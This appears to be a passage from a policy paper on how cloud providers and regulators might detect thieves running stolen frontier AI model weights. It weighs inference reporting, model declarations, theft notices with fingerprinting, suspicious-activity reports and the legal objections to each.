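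Congress would probably have to authorise checks on Americans. The 2024 proposal relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which covers transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition argued that the proposal already exceeded this authority by making providers collect information from Americans to identify foreign customers. The Remote Access Security Act would not authorise checks on Americans, because it deals with access by foreign persons.

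### Reporting large amounts of inference

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) proposes that cloud companies track large amounts of inference. A provider would report any customer whose inference used more computing than the model's training did, by a set amount, unless the customer was trusted or authorised. Regulators could then investigate. The paper concedes that this would be more intrusive than watching for large training runs, because someone has to find out what the computing is for.

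Inference takes about a third as many operations per token as training, so a model must process three times as many tokens as it was trained on before its inference uses as much computation as its training did. If the developer trained the 2-trillion-parameter model on 30 trillion tokens, the thief would have to process 90 trillion to reach that point. A service with DeepSeek's early-2025 traffic would take about seven months, a thousand agents would take 47 years, and a team of 20 experts would take more than 4,000 years. The proposal could expose someone selling access to a stolen model on a large scale, but not a criminal group using it privately.

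The provider would also need to know which model the customer was running and how much computing had gone into training it. A thief could falsely claim to be running a model with a much larger training run to raise the limit.

A short burst of inference can matter even when it uses little computing in total. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) explains that a user might apply 100,000 times the usual computing to a few important tasks and get results comparable to those of a more advanced model. Many current techniques stop improving results well before that point, though developers are working to extend them. If a task normally takes 10,000 tokens and a thief uses a billion instead, a model with 100 billion active parameters would perform 2 × 10²⁰ operations, which is one five-hundred-thousandth of 10²⁶. The thief's 64 H100s could finish in three to six hours.

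*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) proposes counting some inference towards the training threshold, by converting inference beyond the most efficient amount into an equivalent amount of training. In its example, using 1,000 times the efficient amount counts as roughly a hundredfold increase in training. With that much inference, a stolen model trained with 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations would count as 1.8 × 10²⁷, well above 10²⁶. But the proposal is meant for developers who avoid a threshold by training a smaller model and using more compute for inference. A cloud provider could not make this calculation for a customer, because it sees the total use of its chips and not how much computing went into each task.

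A simpler, hypothetical rule would require providers to report anyone who used 64 H100s, or the equivalent in memory, for 30 days. It would cover the thousand agents and every larger service, though the thief would have paid about $126,000 in rent by then. It would miss short jobs, and a thief could switch providers on day 29 unless providers compared their records. Rahman and Tajdari cite an argument by Seferis and Fist that regulators can detect training split among providers if each provider can classify its workloads. Classification would not help much with inference, because the thief's workload would look like ordinary lawful use to each provider.

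Requiring providers to report to the government also raises a legal problem that requiring them only to keep records does not. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a privacy organisation, argued that most of the cloud companies involved are "remote computing services" under the Stored Communications Act. That law generally requires the government to get a subpoena, court order or warrant before a provider hands over a customer's name, address or payment details, and it may require a court order for login records. The organisation concluded that providers would break the law by filing the proposed reports on training, and the same argument would apply to reports on inference.

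If Commerce had the necessary investigative power, it could avoid this problem by asking only for totals without names and then getting a subpoena for particular customers. Otherwise, Congress would have to create an exception.

### Asking customers which model they run

A provider could require every customer above a threshold to name the model it runs, its developer, and the source of the weights. No government appears to have proposed this for cloud customers. The closest suggestion in the 2024 comments came from the Internet Infrastructure Coalition. It wanted a safe harbour that would protect providers from liability if they relied on a customer's own statement about whether its model met the legal definition of a large model. It cited as precedent television rules that let distributors rely on programmers' certifications unless the distributors know, or should know, that the certifications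 are false.

The source of the weights is the most useful part of the declaration. A company that had bought weights from an intruder would have to name a seller, and the provider could ask for the licence. If the declared developer had never licensed the model to anyone, the provider would know immediately something was wrong. Having to declare a source might also prompt companies to question their sellers more closely. If the rule made false declarations a crime, prosecutors would have an alternative to the trade-secret charge, although they would still have to prove which model the customer had run.

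A dishonest customer would probably name a published model of similar size. Someone running the stolen 2-trillion-parameter model could claim to be running a modified version of Kimi K3, and the provider would have little reason to doubt it based on memory use and power draw. The provider could send test prompts, but the customer could load the real Kimi K3 for the test and switch back afterwards.

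Special hardware might prevent this substitution. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes chips that produce "receipts" for their workloads. A customer could use them to prove that a deployed model had already been checked. The paper also describes "compute accounting", in which an operator shows that its receipts add up to the full capacity of its machines. If the receipts for 64 chips accounted for every hour of use with the published Kimi K3 weights, there would be no time left to run a stolen model.

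For a private model, the customer would need receipts tracing it to a lawful training run. A thief would lack these, but so would a company that trained its model before receipts existed. An early version of the system would therefore have to accept other evidence, such as a contract with the developer, which a thief could forge.

The declaration could be cheap. At 20 minutes each, 11,800 declarations would take 3,930 hours and cost about $464,000 at the Bureau's rate for a manager's time. Customers might object more to revealing which models they use than to the cost, especially when the cloud provider sells competing models. A provider could keep the declaration in a restricted file and give it to investigators only under legal process, but then fewer people could spot a suspicious answer.

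### Notices of theft from developers

A developer that discovers a theft could send cloud providers a confidential notice with the date, the approximate size of the files, their hashes, any IP addresses from the intrusion, and a way to test for the model. No one appears to have publicly proposed such a system, though researchers have developed some of the techniques it would need.

*FIT-Print* (2025), a study of model fingerprints, describes how a developer can register a model and its fingerprint with a trusted third party that records the time. If two parties later claim the same model, the verifier rejects the claim with the later timestamp. A similar register could protect cloud customers against false notices from competitors. Developers would have to register a model before anyone could steal it, or a thief could register it first.

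A notice might work as follows:

1. The developer registers a fingerprint when it finishes training the model.
2. After a theft, it sends the verifier the evidence and the details of the stolen files.
3. The verifier checks the claim and passes the details to a small group of cleared staff at each provider.
4. The providers search their records for matching addresses, payment details and large uploads since the theft.
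5. They examine the few customers that match and, where the law permits, ask them to take a fingerprint test.

As in the earlier example, a notice would leave providers with far fewer customers to check, so the search would be fairly cheap. If developers sent 20 notices a year and each of 25 large providers spent 40 hours on every notice, the work would take 20,000 hours a year and cost about $2.4 million at the Bureau's rate for a manager.

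Testing the suspect model is more difficult. *LiteGuard* (2026) relies on test questions, which a private user would not voluntarily let anyone ask. *EverTracer* needs the model's text and the probabilities behind it, and it assumes that a thief may remove parts of the model, train it further, merge it with another or block suspicious questions. A customer who could lose an account over a match would have good reason to try all of these.

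Developers might also hesitate to send notices. News of a theft could harm the developer's reputation or share price, and some of the largest cloud companies build rival models. An independent verifier could withhold the developer's name, though the size of the files might reveal it. A leak would be worse, because it could prompt the thief to move the weights. Notices also cannot help with a theft that the developer has not detected.

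For notices to work, providers would need legal protection when they suspend a customer in good faith, and customers would need a quick way to appeal. American copyright law has a similar system, under which a website host can avoid liability by removing material after a valid notice. People have sometimes misused it to remove lawful material. Misuse could do more harm here, since a mistaken suspension might shut down a hospital's software or a company's main product.

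### Suspicious-activity reports

American banks must report certain transactions that they suspect involve crime, generally within 30 days of detecting them. They may not tell the customer about the report, and the law protects them from lawsuits over it. Similar reports on suspicious inference are a hypothetical extension of the KYC scheme that Egan and Heim borrowed from banking, although the Bureau asked in 2024 whether providers should report red flags.

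A provider might report a small trading company that pays for thousands of accelerators, several customers who share a payment card, or a customer who declares one model but uploads files of a very different size. Such reports would suit cases like Megaspeed, in which outsiders had doubts about a company's funding and ownership long before the government acted. The duty to report could apply early because the provider would need only suspicion, not knowledge of a theft. The government could also combine reports from several providers, none of which had enough information on its own.

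The number of reports would be a serious weakness. American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious-activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year, partly because a bank risks a penalty for missing a case but usually loses little by filing too often. Cloud companies would have the same incentive. If 25 providers each flagged 500 lawful customers a year, as in the earlier example of a test with a 1 percent error rate, Commerce would receive 12,500 mistaken reports. If each report took 20 hours to review, Commerce would need about 120 full-time staff to review them.

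A rule could reduce the number of reports by requiring two separate grounds for suspicion, at least one unrelated to the technical workload. Even then, the reports would miss a company that had bought stolen weights but had a real business, enough money and a believable need for the chips. Congress would also have to create an exception to the Stored Communications Act, as it would for routine reports on inference.

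Providers might share warnings with one another before sending names to the government. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* mentions the institute's study, with the Cyber Threat Alliance, of a "consortium" approach to preventing abuse of cloud services, in which participating providers could qualify for an exemption from identity checks. A consortium could also distribute theft notices. But if its members were exempt from the checks, it might improve detection while leaving investigators with fewer records.

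### Objections from the 2024 consultation

Many of the 522 comments on the 2024 proposal (docket DOC-2021-0007) would apply at least as strongly to rules on inference.

**Surveillance and stolen identity data.** The Consumer Choice Center (2024) warned that cloud companies would have to store names, addresses, card numbers and login details that hackers might steal. The Center for Democracy & Technology expected many providers to keep copies of Americans' passports to prove they had checked customers' identities. It was particularly concerned about journalists and dissidents, and thought that keeping foreigners' data for two years conflicted with the principle in European privacy law that companies should not hold personal data they do not need.

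A threshold of 64 chips would address much of this objection, because very few journalists or dissidents need that much computing. For customers above the threshold, Commerce could adopt the organisation's suggestion that providers promptly destroy the documents Americans use to prove their status. Providers could still keep names and payment details, which are more useful for tracing a thief from one account to another. The threshold would do less to protect the privacy of businesses above it, especially if they had to declare their models.

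**The evidence that identity checks work is weak.** Eleven trade associations argued in a joint letter, published by CCIA, that attackers would give false information. Like the Internet Infrastructure Coalition, they relied on a 2023 report by the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, which advises the president. The report found that verifying foreign customers was unlikely to reduce the abuse of American infrastructure, and the committee warned that demand for false identities would expand the market for them.

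The committee's evidence was limited, since it acknowledged that nobody had briefed it on rigorous studies comparing the possible policies. It was also considering hackers who can use any cheap server and replace it within minutes. A thief who needs 64 linked accelerators has fewer sellers to choose from and more to lose when one closes the account. Identity checks are therefore more promising for large AI rentals, though nobody has tested this.

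The Internet Infrastructure Coalition complained that the definition of infrastructure as a service was so vague that it might cover blog hosting and virtual private networks. BSA asked for a clearer definition and for separate regulations under the two executive orders. The Center for Democracy & Technology thought that if malicious activity included disinformation, almost any large model could count as useful for it. The US-China Business Council said the AI reporting duty did not match what companies could do.

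A threshold based on memory or processing performance would be much clearer than a test of what a model might do, and the provider could apply it using its own billing records. Commerce could also put the number in the regulation and invite comments before changing it. The coalition argued that the Bureau's plan to set the technical conditions later, in "interpretive rules", would unlawfully bypass public comment. Even a clear threshold can produce false alarms. Feldgoise and Dohmen pointed out that a threshold set too low produces more cases than officials can review, while one set too high misses dangerous models.

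Amazon Web Services warned that the Commerce Department's proposal might lead customers to move to foreign clouds or to less secure machines of their own (Friedman, 2024, *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal*). Such a move would hurt American companies and leave American investigators with less information. The CCIA letter suggested limiting the AI reports to countries of concern, which would spare customers in allied countries but also exempt a thief with a front company in one of them.

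Allied governments do not appear to have comparable rules. Crowell & Moring's *Who I(aa)S Your Foreign Customer?* noted in February 2024 that none had announced similar identification requirements. The European Union's AI Act mainly regulates those who develop, supply and use AI, and its training threshold does not appear to count inference, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*. Feldgoise and Dohmen therefore recommended proceeding with identity checks but delaying reports on AI models until allies had agreed to matching rules.

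Export controls now offer another way to reach foreign clouds. The 2026 rules already make some foreign recipients of advanced chips screen their customers. Commerce could attach a similar condition to all exports of such chips, so that a data centre in Malaysia or France would have to identify anyone renting enough of them to run a large model. This would reduce the advantage of moving to a foreign cloud, but it would not cover clouds that use Chinese chips. Allied governments might also object to American rules on their companies' domestic customers, particularly if providers had to send names to Washington.
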